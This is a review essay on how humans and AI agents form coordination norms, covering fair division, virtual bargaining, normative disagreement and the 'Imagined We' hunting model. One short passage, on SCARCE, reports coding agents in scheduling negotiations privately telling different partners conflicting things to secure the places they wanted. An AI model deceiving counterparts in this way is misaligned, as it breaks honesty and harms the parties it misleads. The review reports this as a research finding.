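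Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, looked for norms in a game with a milder conflict. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each earns 50 points for crossing first but loses heavily in a collision. In 3,456 encounters, the player with the better starting position and speed tended to go first. When neither player had that advantage, the vehicle went first more often, and it also lost less in a collision. The best encounters also became predictable early, with one player pressing ahead while the other yielded.

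Yang and colleagues wrote these three principles into the prompts of language models and then trained smaller models to follow them. When the resulting agent played with people in real time, the total score was 43% higher than when two people played together. Who has the advantage and who is yielding to whom are facts about the players relative to each other, so the zero weight for agent-relative features in the courtyards may be particular to that task.

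### Changing the partner as well as the task

A community's norm has to survive a change of partner. The model in *From partners to populations* (2021) predicts that people partly reset their conventions when they meet someone new, but grow more willing to carry expectations over as they meet more partners. Mohan and Biro paired 21 experienced players with newcomers. The 13 pairs that reached a shared colour ranking did so faster than pairs of beginners with the same instructions, taking 121 trials on average compared with 174.5. But the new rankings did not match the experienced players' old ones. After a wait of 42 to 126 days, only two of the experienced players could reliably recall their earlier ranking, so most had little left to pass on except how to coordinate.

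Artificial agents need varied training to cope with either change. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, agents trained on a single Overcooked kitchen with two standard methods scored nothing in 100 new kitchens. They had apparently learned low-level sequences, such as going to the third square from the left, instead of the steps of making soup. Agents trained across many kitchens collided least with people, which the researchers attributed to a "general norm". But avoiding collisions helps with almost any partner, so, unlike a convention, it need not depend on what others expect.

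*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents trained in many different places still need conventions. In one of its tasks, two agents score only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many layouts handled new layouts well, but did worse with new partners because each had formed its own conventions. Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with a population of such partners, also across many layouts, and had it predict what would happen next. With new partners in new places, it scored about twice as much as the agents trained only with copies of themselves. It also outscored every rival method when 73 people played Overcooked with it. Its internal states carried information about its partner's skill, so it was adjusting to the partner in a way that fixed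 feature weights would not allow.

Language models can have trouble extracting a general principle from examples. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gave models examples of successful play from three other games, including one where the players set up a convention and kept to it. The models still did not coordinate reliably in a new game, but every pairing did when given a text that spelled out the principles of coordination. The sample was too small to show whether the examples had helped at all.

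## Fair division and turn-taking

The players in the Hallway wanted the same outcome, so neither minded who used which row. When one role has a higher reward than the other, a pair that has learned to cooperate still has to settle who gets it. On the detour grid, the 2016 planner settles this through the weight w, which can leave one player with the worse role permanently. Two housemates who each own a car but share one parking space might instead alternate weeks. Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, start from this example and ask when pairs share evenly and when they tolerate an unequal arrangement.

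### The utility of a joint plan

Yu and Thompson's model is a group-agent that plans over a whole series of rounds. A joint plan τ lists what both players do in each round, and its utility is

U(τ) = w_j R_j(τ) + w_f R_f(τ) − w_c C(τ)

R_j is the joint reward, which counts both players equally. R_f is fairness, which is highest when the players end up with the same amount. C is the plan's complexity, and the three weights set how much each term matters. The softmax rule gives each plan its probability: P(τ) ∝ e^(βU(τ)).

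The complexity of a plan is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Programs are built from two operations: *repeat*, which does something a given number of times, and *concat*, which puts one thing after another. Let A stand for "Blue gets the better space" and B for "Yellow gets the better space". Over four rounds, "always A" is repeat(A, 4), which takes one operation. "Alternate A and B" is repeat(concat(A, B), 2), which takes two. The sequence A, A, B, B is just as fair as alternating, but it takes three operations, the most that any four-round plan needs. Yu and Thompson allow that the penalty for complexity could reflect the effort of thinking up a plan or the difficulty of coordinating it with someone else.

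### A car park with three price lists

In the experiment, pairs of players chose parking spaces on 12 simulated days without communicating. The car park had two orange spaces and two purple ones. Players got a discount if they both parked in the same colour zone, and paid a high price if they chose the same space. Each player earned a bonus for keeping their own costs down. They saw each other's choices after every day but did not know how many days there would be. The orange spaces cost 10 each after the discount in every condition, while the purple prices varied between conditions.

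| Condition | Pairs | Purple prices | Daily total, orange | Daily total, purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Conflict | 51 | 8 and 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Unavoidable Compromise | 51 | 1 and 13 | 20 | 14 |
| Fairness vs. Complexity | 42 | 1 and 8 | 20 | 9 |

With the No Conflict prices, keeping to one orange space each is the cheapest plan for the pair, and it is also fair and simple. With the Unavoidable Compromise prices, every plan has a drawback. Staying in orange is the most expensive for the pair, at 120 per player over the 12 days. Keeping to one purple space each is unfair, because it costs one player 12 and the other 156. Alternating between the purple spaces costs each player 84 but is more complex.

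Yu and Thompson classified what pairs did in the last four days. They counted a pattern as a norm if the pair kept to it for at least two days in a row. This is a much looser test than asking whether the players expected it of each other. In No Conflict, pairs overwhelmingly settled on fixed orange spaces. In Unavoidable Compromise, this was still the most common result, but its share was an estimated 46 percentage points lower than in No Conflict, and failure to form a norm was 24 points more common. Fairness vs. Complexity had higher rates than No Conflict of fixed purple spaces (by 48 points), alternation (by 10 points) and failure to form a norm (by 18 points). Alternation was fairly rare throughout.

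Failures may have been common in Unavoidable Compromise because players had different plans in mind. If two players independently pick one of three plans at random, they agree a third of the time. If both favour the same plan and each independently picks it 90% of the time, they agree at least 81% of the time.

Each player also wrote down a strategy before meeting their partner, and Yu and Thompson used the language model GPT-4 to sort the strategies into the same categories as the norms. For each of the three main norms, use rose by 27 or 28 points with each player in a pair who had described it. The norms therefore came partly from plans players had made beforehand.

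Pairs accepted fixed purple spaces more often when the price gap was 7 than when it was 12, and Yu and Thompson infer that people's aversion to unfairness is graded. But the prices also changed whether the worse-off player lost money by accepting. In Unavoidable Compromise, that player pays 13 in purple instead of 10 in orange. In Fairness vs. Complexity, that player pays 8 in purple and saves money by accepting. A player who cared only about their own costs would therefore refuse the worse purple space in the first condition and accept it in the second.

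### Which terms the model needs

Yu and Thompson fitted the model to 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual mix of norms with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The full model scored 0.14, compared with 0.63 for a version without the complexity penalty and 0.57 for a version with only that penalty. To check whether the full model was flexible enough to fit any data, they also fitted it to 1,000 randomly generated datasets, and its average score was 0.32.

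The restricted versions do so badly because they can give fixed orange spaces a probability of at most one in eight, whereas most pairs in No Conflict kept to them. Over four days, two players can divide the orange spaces in 16 ways, all with the same costs, and each player keeps the same space in only two of them. Without a complexity penalty, the model scores all 16 equally, which gives the limit of one in eight. With only a complexity penalty, the limit is the same because the model scores the two fixed divisions no better than the 14 other ways of repeating one pair of choices every day, including those where the players collide.

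The comparison shows that complexity and reward both matter, but it does not isolate fairness, because Yu and Thompson did not test a version with only joint reward and complexity. The choices in Unavoidable Compromise provide some of the missing evidence. Fixed purple spaces carry a smaller total penalty for the pair than fixed orange ones and are equally simple, so a model without fairness would favour purple, yet more pairs chose orange. Fairness would explain this, but so would the reluctance of the player facing a penalty of 13.

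The best-fitting weights were 1.43 for joint reward and 0.22 for fairness, with complexity fixed at 0.33. Yu and Thompson conclude that people care most about joint reward. But the complexity weight applies to each operation, while the other two apply to the whole range from the worst outcome to the best. The most complex plan therefore scores 0.67 lower on complexity than the simplest, a difference three times the most that fairness can add.

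These weights also explain why the model rarely predicts turn-taking. Alternating between the purple spaces adds one operation to the fixed plan, which subtracts 0.33 from its value, while the gain in fairness adds at most 0.22. With the fitted β of 13, each fixed plan is therefore more than four times as probable as each alternating one, however unequal the prices. The weights come from strangers who played for a median of 12 minutes and earned small bonuses. Housemates who expect to share a parking space for years might well give fairness more weight.

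The model describes the mix of norms across pairs, but not how any one pair arrives at its norm. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot represent a player who notices what the partner is doing and joins in. Yu and Thompson propose adding inverse planning to address this.

### Acting on an agreement that nobody made

A rival account derives fair division from virtual bargaining, in which people do what they would have agreed to if they had talked. *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) outlines this account formally. An agreement is *feasible* if neither player can benefit by breaking it in a way that harms the other. The best feasible agreement has the largest product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, a measure from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

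Maximizing the product of the payoffs can lead to a different choice than maximizing the group-agent's total. Suppose two players can coordinate on payoffs of 10 and 1 or on payoffs of 5 each, and get nothing if they fail. A group-agent that weights both players equally prefers 10 and 1, because the total is 11 instead of 10. Bargainers prefer 5 each, because the product is 25 instead of 10. Misyak and Chater argue that both players know, without asking, that the one who would get 1 would never agree to the unequal split.

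This gives a mixed result when applied to the car park. Suppose the players would fall back on the orange spaces if they could not agree. In Unavoidable Compromise, fixed purple spaces would leave one player 3 points a day worse off than that, so that player would refuse. In Fairness vs. Complexity, the same arrangement would gain one player 9 points a day and the other 2, so both could accept it. This matches the shift in what pairs did. But alternating would gain each player 5.5 points a day, and the product of those gains is 30.25, compared with 18 for fixed spaces. Bargainers with no dislike of complexity would therefore take turns, which few pairs did.

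Misyak and Chater tested the feasibility condition with a modified prisoner's dilemma. Players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the partner gets 10. A third option, the boobytrap, works like cooperation, except that the player gets 1 point less and a partner who defects gets −100. Cooperating always earns a point more than setting a boobytrap, so standard theory predicts that nobody will set one and both players will defect. Virtual bargainers can agree to set boobytraps just often enough to deter defection, with a probability slightly above 1 in 14.

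Eighteen students defected in 92.5% of choices in the ordinary dilemma. With the boobytrap available to both players, they defected in 8.9%, set boobytraps in 21.7% and cooperated in the rest, and mutual defection never occurred. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that some players may have enjoyed seeing a partner do badly, or may have chosen boobytraps by mistake often enough to deter others, and they propose experiments to separate these explanations. Their theory also predicts defection in the ordinary one-shot dilemma, so it does not explain why many people cooperate there.

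In *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) use virtual bargaining to explain where the "we" gets its goals, which team reasoning leaves open. The group's goals are whatever its members would have agreed on, and that agreement need not be fair. If a chief executive and a new employee arrive at a restaurant table with one good seat and one bad one, both know who would win the argument, so the executive takes the good seat without discussion. Two friends who each care about the other's comfort may both pick middling seats. Chater and colleagues suggest that social norms are patterns left by many improvised agreements of this kind.

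Gold and Colman object that people have no reason to act on an agreement they never made. They cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and add that players have no rational grounds to expect others to keep to one. This is a strong objection to virtual bargaining as a theory of what rational players should do, but a weaker one to the psychological claim that people actually coordinate this way. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of such theories, people often behave as if they had negotiated, even though they did not consciously imagine a negotiation.

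### Taking turns by the colour of a dice

Le Pargneux and colleagues tested tacit agreement in a game where two players earn the most together when one gets less than the other. In each of 30 rounds, both privately decide whether to press a button. In a typical round, if only one presses, that player gets 7 points and the other gets 3. If neither presses, each gets 1. If both press, each gets 0 in the first experiment and −1 in the second. If exactly one player presses in every round, the pair earns 300 points in total, which could be split 150 each or 210 and 90.

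Each player has a colour, red or blue, and both see the roll of a coloured dice before choosing whether to press. They can use the dice like a traffic light, each pressing only when their own colour comes up. Pressing only on the other player's colour works equally well. They can also ignore the dice and alternate, or one player can press every time.

The model keeps a running count for each type of round, such as blue rounds or odd-numbered ones. A count rises by one when the partner presses in that type of round and falls by one when the partner does not. The higher the counts for the current round, the less likely the player is to press. Two weights, fitted separately for each person, set how much the colour and odd-even counts affect this likelihood. For example, if the partner has pressed in all three blue rounds so far, a player with a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on odd-even would press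 in the next blue round with a probability of about 5%.

In the first experiment, Le Pargneux and colleagues recruited 125 people and analysed data from 118 of them. The dice had red, blue and yellow faces, and the payoffs varied from round to round. Players pressed in 72% of rounds when their own colour came up, 58% when yellow came up and 45% when their partner's colour came up. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

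The second experiment had 133 participants, 126 of whom were included in the analysis. It kept the payoffs constant and used a red-and-blue die, a green-and-yellow one or an all-yellow one. The table compares the model with three rivals. A player is "best fitted" by the model with the lowest BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters.

| Model | Correct, first experiment | Players best fitted | Correct, second experiment | Players best fitted |
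|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit agreement | 67.0% | 24 | 73.6% | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 30 | 59.7% | 18 |
| Repeat last choice | 60.2% | 0 | 54.3% | 0 |
| Random | 50.0% | 26 | 50.0% | 19 |

The agreement model had the best average score in both experiments, but in the first, reinforcement learning and random choice were each the best fit for more players. Under AIC, a score with a lighter penalty for extra parameters, the agreement model was the best fit for the most players in that experiment, with 36.

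Even the clearer second experiment is weak evidence for bargaining. The reinforcement learner tracked only the overall payoff from pressing, so it could not learn to press on red and hold back on blue. The agreement model's better performance shows that people take the type of round into account. But a selfish player who used the same counts to predict the partner's choice would also act as the agreement model predicts, because pressing earns more when the partner holds back and holding back earns more when the partner presses. Le Pargneux and colleagues plan to test more sophisticated alternatives.

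Pairs often settled on unequal arrangements. In the second experiment, 29 pairs, a little under half, kept to complementary strategies for at least 24 rounds. Nine of these pairs used the colours and nine alternated, but in the other 11, one player always pressed and the other never did. These 11 pairs would have earned the same total points by sharing evenly.

After two players settle on an arrangement, circumstances may change so that a different one would be better for both. Le Pargneux, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The trade-off between rule-based thinking and mutual benefit in tacit coordination*, collected 22,680 choices from 252 people in a game where precedent conflicted with mutual benefit. A model that combined virtual bargaining with inferences about the joint plan behind past choices outperformed the alternative models.

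### When agents learn different ideas of fairness

The pairs of agents so far could adjust to each other as they played. Two companies might instead train negotiating agents separately and let them meet only afterwards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how such agents can fail to cooperate even when each is trying to be fair. In one game, two players each choose a Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S) concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

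| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants the highest total chooses B, since 5 is more than 4. A player who wants the best outcome for whoever is worse off chooses S, since 2 is more than 1. Nash's product is highest when the players toss a coin that both can see, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three principles are impartial, meaning that swapping the players would not change the choice. If one agent has learned to maximise the total and the other to help the worse-off player, they go to different concerts every time and earn nothing.

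Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It does not arise if the payoffs are 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, because every impartial principle then leads to a fair coin toss. It also does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In their experiments, agents trained separately usually cooperated in such dilemmas. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones.

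One of these games takes place on a grid, so the agents must also learn the moves. Both players must step on a "cooperation" coin at the same time to collect it, and one gains more than the other. A "disagreement" coin goes to a single player. Collecting only cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff. An agent that dislikes inequality would let the player who gains less take a disagreement coin now and then. The algorithm is a version of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative policy for a given principle and punishes partners who depart from it. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two principles, and 0 means a complete failure to cooperate.

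| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: highest total | Player 2: less inequality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement gives 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. A likely reason is that the result depends on which player wants more equality. If the disadvantaged player takes extra coins to even the split, a partner who cares only about the total treats this as cheating and punishes it. If the advantaged player is willing to share, the other never asks for more, so there is nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents sometimes punished moves that served an impartial principle.

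The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy that can follow different norms in different circumstances. The agent accepts a set of principles and starts with one. When the partner departs from it, the agent checks whether the partner is following another principle in the set. If so, the agent picks again from the set. It punishes only if no accepted principle explains the partner's behaviour. In the seating that scored 0.12, making one player flexible raises the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it is. The players still fail if their sets have no principle in common.

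A flexible agent can earn less than a stubborn one. In the concert game, a flexible player 1 who meets a partner that accepts only S gets 2 instead of 4. Each company therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different principles get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents follow different norms, and each norm is an equilibrium when both follow it, neither agent can earn more than it would if both followed the norm that is worse for it. In the concert game, this limits player 1 to at most 2 and player 2 to at most 1. A policy that does better against mismatched partners is no longer part of an equilibrium, so others can exploit it.

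Language models showed a similar weakness in *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players divide their resources between conquest and the welfare of their own people. The models achieved high welfare overall but could be exploited. Stastny and colleagues had also suggested that agents might settle disagreements by discussing which principles to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) explores a similar idea by giving agents opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and having them deliberate over how to divide resources when no division can satisfy every framework.

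### Where the concern for fairness comes from

In most of these models, as in the 2016 planner, researchers build fairness in, as a term in the utility or a principle to follow. The particular arrangement emerges from play, such as who takes which purple space or whether a pair decides by the dice or by odd and even rounds.

Virtual bargaining comes closest to an exception, because it can produce equal splits among players who care only about themselves. If two players divide 100 points and get nothing without an agreement, Nash's formula, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each player 50. Misyak and Chater suggest that this is why people so often offer half in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it as too low. They propose a test with a third player who has no say. A concern for fairness should give this player an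 equal share, whereas bargaining might give them less. But the equal split depends on both players getting the same amount if they fail to agree, and on Nash's formula, which the theorist has to supply. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater concedes that a psychologist can leave the theory of bargaining to someone else, but a programmer who wants a machine to use virtual bargaining needs such a theory.

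*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by prompting a language model to list the possible actions, simulate a negotiation among everyone affected and report what they would agree to, setting aside any other moral ideas it has learned. The missing theory then has to come from the model's training.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) compares societies of simulated harvesters with and without a built-in rule to help whoever is worst off. Societies with the rule developed fairer norms, and their worst-off members did better.

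Language models tend towards fairness even when no one has written it into a utility function. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites findings by Bhattacharya and colleagues that fairness in the models' bargaining comes from pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text, and evidence from Lewis and colleagues that further training to maximise reward eliminated even splits in a negotiation game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), total gains could look similar even when the bargainers followed different norms: people made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents built to maximise their gains rejected many.

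*SCARCE* (2026) describes coding agents that bargain over places in a shared schedule. Some accepted a later place so that a rival could meet its deadline. One refused to let the order of arrival break ties, on the grounds that no earlier round had established such a rule. Agents also privately told different partners conflicting things to get the places they wanted.

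## Hunters who infer what "we" are chasing

Three hunters who come upon four equally good animals have to agree on one while they are already running. If each chases a different animal, they may catch none. The 2016 group-agent can't solve this problem by itself, because it has no way to choose between equally good plans and its habits take several rounds to form. Tao Gao's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has a model in which hunters settle on a target within a single chase, because each infers which animal "we" seem to be chasing.

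The group calls this model the Imagined We. Each hunter imagines a single agent that controls the whole team, much as a person controls their limbs, and treats everyone's movements, including its own, as that agent's behaviour. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) bases this on Margaret Gilbert's idea that people with a joint commitment act as a body. The "we" exists only in the hunters' minds, and each hunter may imagine it a little differently.

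### From a split to an agreement

Each hunter keeps a probability for every target, which is its estimate of how likely it is that "we" are after that one. It then repeats four steps throughout the chase:

1. It draws one target at random according to these probabilities, so a target with a probability of 0.7 comes up 70% of the time.
2. It plans how the whole team should chase that target, which gives a move for every hunter.
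3. It makes its own move and expects the others to make theirs.
4. It observes what everyone did and updates its probabilities.

The update is Bayes' rule, applied to the moves of the whole team:

P(target | everyone's moves) ∝ P(everyone's moves | target) × P(target)

Suppose Blue and Yellow face one stag on the left and one on the right, and each starts with a 50/50 belief about which stag "we" are chasing. A hunter steps towards the stag it has drawn with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. At first, Blue draws the left stag and Yellow draws the right.

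| Moment | Blue steps | Yellow steps | Probability of these moves if "we" want the left stag | If "we" want the right stag | Belief in the left stag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | Left | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Left | Left | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.996 |

The hunters learn nothing from the split at the first moment, so they draw again. At the second moment both step left by chance, which makes the left stag 16 times as likely as the right. After that, both usually draw the left stag. If one of them steps right at the third moment, the moves are again equally likely under both goals, and the belief that they are chasing the left stag stays at 0.94.

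In this example the two hunters always hold the same beliefs, because they start from the same probabilities and see the same moves. They disagree at first only because they happen to draw different stags, and they come to agree by chance. At 50/50 they step the same way half the time, so their first joint step takes two moments on average. Hunters who simply followed each other could do worse, because after the first moment Blue would turn right and Yellow left, and they might keep swapping sides like the best-responders in the Hallway. An Imagined We hunter also counts its own move as evidence, so it has no more reason to switch than to stay.

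Adding a third hunter helps the group agree on a stag faster, because three hunters cannot split evenly between two stags. If two step left and one steps right, the left stag becomes four times as likely as the right to be the group's target, and all three hunters raise its probability to 0.8.

Tang, Stacy and colleagues first tested the model in 2020 with two simulated hunters, in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, without comparing it with people or a rival model. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* summarises this work and notes that the hunters could commit to one of many goals even when their observations were noisy and their models uncertain. In the example above, if Blue misread the direction of Yellow's steps a fifth of the time, seeing a joint step to the left would make the left stag 8.5 times as likely for Blue, instead of 16 times. Such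 noise slows agreement but doesn't prevent it. It also means that the hunters' beliefs can differ, so each has its own version of "we".

The model handles a narrower problem than the 2016 planner did. Its hunters have no competitive mode and never consider whether to cooperate. They know from the start that the team wants a single target and infer only which one.

### Students, simulated hunters and stags

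For the 2022 study, Tang and colleagues put 33 students in 11 teams of three. Each student used a game controller to steer a coloured circle on their own monitor, and the computer controlled one, two or four stags. The stags moved faster than the hunters, so a lone hunter had little chance of catching one. The team earned a point whenever any hunter touched a stag. Gong, Tang and colleagues report in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting* that a touch meant coming within 2.5 degrees of visual angle on a screen 38 degrees wide. Teams played 20 trials with each number of stags and could communicate only through their movements.

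The researchers ran the same hunts with Imagined We teams and with reward-sharing teams. The reward-sharing hunters learned by trial and error, using MADDPG, a standard algorithm for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Zhao (2023) explains in *Imagined We* that each hunter has one neural network that chooses its moves and another that evaluates those moves during training, based on what all the agents see and do. Every hunter on these teams received the same reward, and none represented a shared goal.

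The table shows how the number of stags affected the points each type of team earned. The last column gives partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation in scores associated with the number of stags.

| Team | With more stags, the score | F(2, 30) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rose with four stags | 6.58 | 0.31 |
| Imagined We | Did not change significantly | 1.15 (p = 0.331) | 0.07 |
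| Reward sharing | Fell from one to two, and again from two to four | 87.79 | 0.86 |

Extra stags may still have made a small difference for the Imagined We, because a test on 33 scores can easily miss a small effect. But the contrast with the reward-sharing teams is very large.

Tang and colleagues also sorted the touches by how long they lasted, reasoning that a brief touch is only a hit, whereas a long one suggests that the team has cornered the stag. Long touches made up a larger share of the students' touches than of either model's, and the Imagined We had a larger share than the reward-sharing teams. Nobody had told the students to aim for long touches, and neither model had learned to. The students may have cared about catching the stag properly, or they may have found that cornering it was an efficient way to collect points.

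The improvement with four stags does not fit the Imagined We well. Tang and colleagues suggest that people are flexible about their teams, so if two hunters already have a stag under control, the third can go after another, whereas the model always treats all three as one group with one target. A simpler explanation is that with more stags on the screen, the nearest one is closer on average. If Tang and colleagues are right, the students had a joint plan richer than "everyone chases the same stag".

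Tang and colleagues also looked at whether teams concentrated on one stag, but the evidence is confusing. They measured how spread out the touches were using entropy, which has a maximum of 2 bits with four stags. A team that touches four stags 118, 3, 5 and 2 times, for example, has an entropy of about 0.5 bits. With two stags, people's entropy was higher than the Imagined We's and lower than the reward-sharing teams'. With four, people and the Imagined We did not differ significantly, and both had higher entropy than the reward-sharing teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that the reward-sharing hunters were much less consistent in their goals, but the lower entropy of these hunters with four stags suggests the opposite. Zhao, however, reports that people and the Imagined We had higher entropy than the reward-sharing teams with two stags as well.

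Entropy is a poor measure of commitment. A team that corners one stag and then moves together to another has high entropy, even though its members agreed throughout. And if a team manages only two touches in a trial, its entropy can't exceed 1 bit, however badly its members coordinate.

### Playing alongside people

A model that captures how people hunt should be able to take a person's place. Tang and colleagues replaced one hunter in recordings of human teams with a simulated one, then compared which stags the new and original teams touched. Teams with an Imagined We hunter were closer to the originals than teams with a reward-sharing hunter, by 7.67 standard deviations with two stags and 16.65 with four. Because the people and stags in a recording cannot react to the simulated hunter, the test showed that the Imagined We model could follow people's choice of target, but not whether people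 could work with it.

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2025) filled this gap with live teams in *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*. In the first of three experiments, they varied both the number and the speed of the prey. People and the Imagined We model kept performing well throughout, but the reward-sharing teams did not.

In the second experiment, observers rated how much each hunter had contributed to a catch. They gave high ratings to all the hunters in human and Imagined We teams, however far each was from the prey. A distant hunter can contribute by cutting off an escape route, so the ratings suggest that these teams cornered their prey together rather than relying on the closest hunter. The ratings don't show what the hunters had in mind, since observers could give the same ratings to hunters who had learned the same positions by trial and error.

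In the third experiment, people hunted with the models in real time. According to the research group's summary, mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters matched all-human teams in performance and in how the players experienced the teamwork. Both got worse as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of the people. One of the group's demonstration videos shows how this can happen. Two people start chasing the same stag, while a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing another. One of the people eventually gives up, and all three end up following different stags. In another video, an Imagined We hunter switches to the wrong stag just as the two people agree on one, but then rejoins them.

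The results from live teams are the best evidence that the model is a good design for artificial partners, but they are weaker evidence that people reason the same way, because a partner can be easy to work with even if it thinks differently from its teammates.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Yours Is Mine*, tested more directly whether people keep a partner's part of a joint task in mind. Two people searched the same display of pictures, one for animals and the other for plants, and a trial counted as a success only if both answered correctly. In a surprise test afterwards, participants (15 pairs in the first experiment) recognised their partner's targets better than other pictures they had seen. In a later experiment, this advantage remained three days later, and players searched more efficiently when they then swapped targets. The researchers see this as a sign that people represent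 the task as something "we" are doing. But they also describe earlier experiments by a researcher named He, in which people remembered a partner's pictures better even though the two did their tasks separately. Remembering what a neighbour is looking for may therefore not require a joint goal.

### Joint commitment or an easier learning problem?

Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that people cooperate through a joint commitment that enforces a single goal, not simply because they share rewards. The comparison between the two models isn't enough to support this conclusion, because they differ in more than commitment.

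With one stag, the two models are identical, because the Imagined We plans with the moves that reward-sharing hunters learned in the one-stag hunt. With four stags, each Imagined We hunter samples one as its target and plans as if the other stags weren't there, which reduces the problem to the one-stag hunt it has already learned. The researchers trained the reward-sharing hunters from scratch for each number of stags, so those hunters had to learn both how to hunt and how to agree on a target. By contrast, the Imagined We's designers supplied its list of possible goals and the assumption that the team wants exactly one of them.

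The reward-sharing hunters also had a motive to cooperate. Each received the full team reward and was not penalized for moving, so the best plan for the team was also the best for every member. According to Zhao, they nevertheless turned to whichever prey was closest. They had failed to find a good joint plan, and a better learning method might have found one. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports that other trained predators learned to coordinate their hunting with a fairly simple decision rule.

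The Imagined We should also be compared with hunters that have the one-stag skill but no imagined "we". These hunters could each chase the stag closest to the middle of the team, so all three would immediately pick the same stag without inferring anything about each other. If they did as well as the Imagined We, its advantage would come from dividing the problem into choosing a target and chasing it. Alternatively, each hunter could infer each partner's target separately and join the majority. Tang and colleagues did not test either approach in the 2022 study.

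Zhao's thesis contains another experiment that separates the effects of reward from those of a shared intention. Predators hunted a single prey, but now they paid for the force they used, which tempted them to let others do the running. Zhao also varied how they divided the reward. Each predator's share was proportional to

(d + 1 − k)^(−s)

where d is its distance from the prey at the moment of the catch, k is the minimum distance between two agents and s is a "selfishness" setting. At s = 0 all predators get the same. At s = 2, if one predator is right next to the prey and two others are one unit further away, the closest gets 67% and the others about 17% each.

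Predators that shared rewards equally earned nothing once the movement cost reached 0.01, because they stopped moving. Selfish predators kept hunting well even at the highest cost, 0.03. Zhao takes this as evidence that reward-based learning needs something like a shared intention to hold a team together. But the selfish predators had no shared intention either, and changing the reward was enough to get them to hunt. The Imagined We has not solved this problem, because its hunts with several stags had no movement cost and its hunters cannot choose to stay out of the chase.

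### Signals that change what "we" want

The hunters could communicate only by moving. Stacy and colleagues add verbal signals to the Imagined We framework in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*. In their view, a signal changes the mind of "we", whereas an action changes the world, so a signal's value depends on what the partners will do after hearing it.

Their simulated task takes place on a grid with up to nine items, which differ in colour and shape. Only one partner, the signaller, knows which item is the target. If either partner reaches it, both get 8 points, and both lose 1 point for every step taken. The signaller can walk to an item, quit for 0 points or name one feature, such as "red", without penalty. The receiver then gets a turn. With six or more items, every possible signal fits at least two of them.

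The signaller works out the value of a signal in two stages:

P(action | signal) = Σ P(action | goal) P(goal | signal)

Value of signal = Σ P(action | signal) U(action, true target)

The first line predicts the receiver's action from what the signal suggests "we" want. The second averages the results using the signaller's private knowledge of the target.

Suppose "red" fits both the target, which is four steps from the receiver, and another item six steps away. If the receiver is equally likely to go to either, the signal is worth 0.5 × (8 − 4) − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and the signaller should quit. Now suppose the other item is right beside the signaller. The receiver can reason that the signaller would have fetched that one without asking. If this raises the chance that the receiver picks the target to 0.9, the signal is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.

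Toddlers seem to understand this logic. In an experiment that Stacy and colleagues describe, an adult asked for an object when there were two of the same kind, one near the adult and one farther away. The toddlers brought the far one more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full, presumably because an adult with free hands could have picked up the near one.

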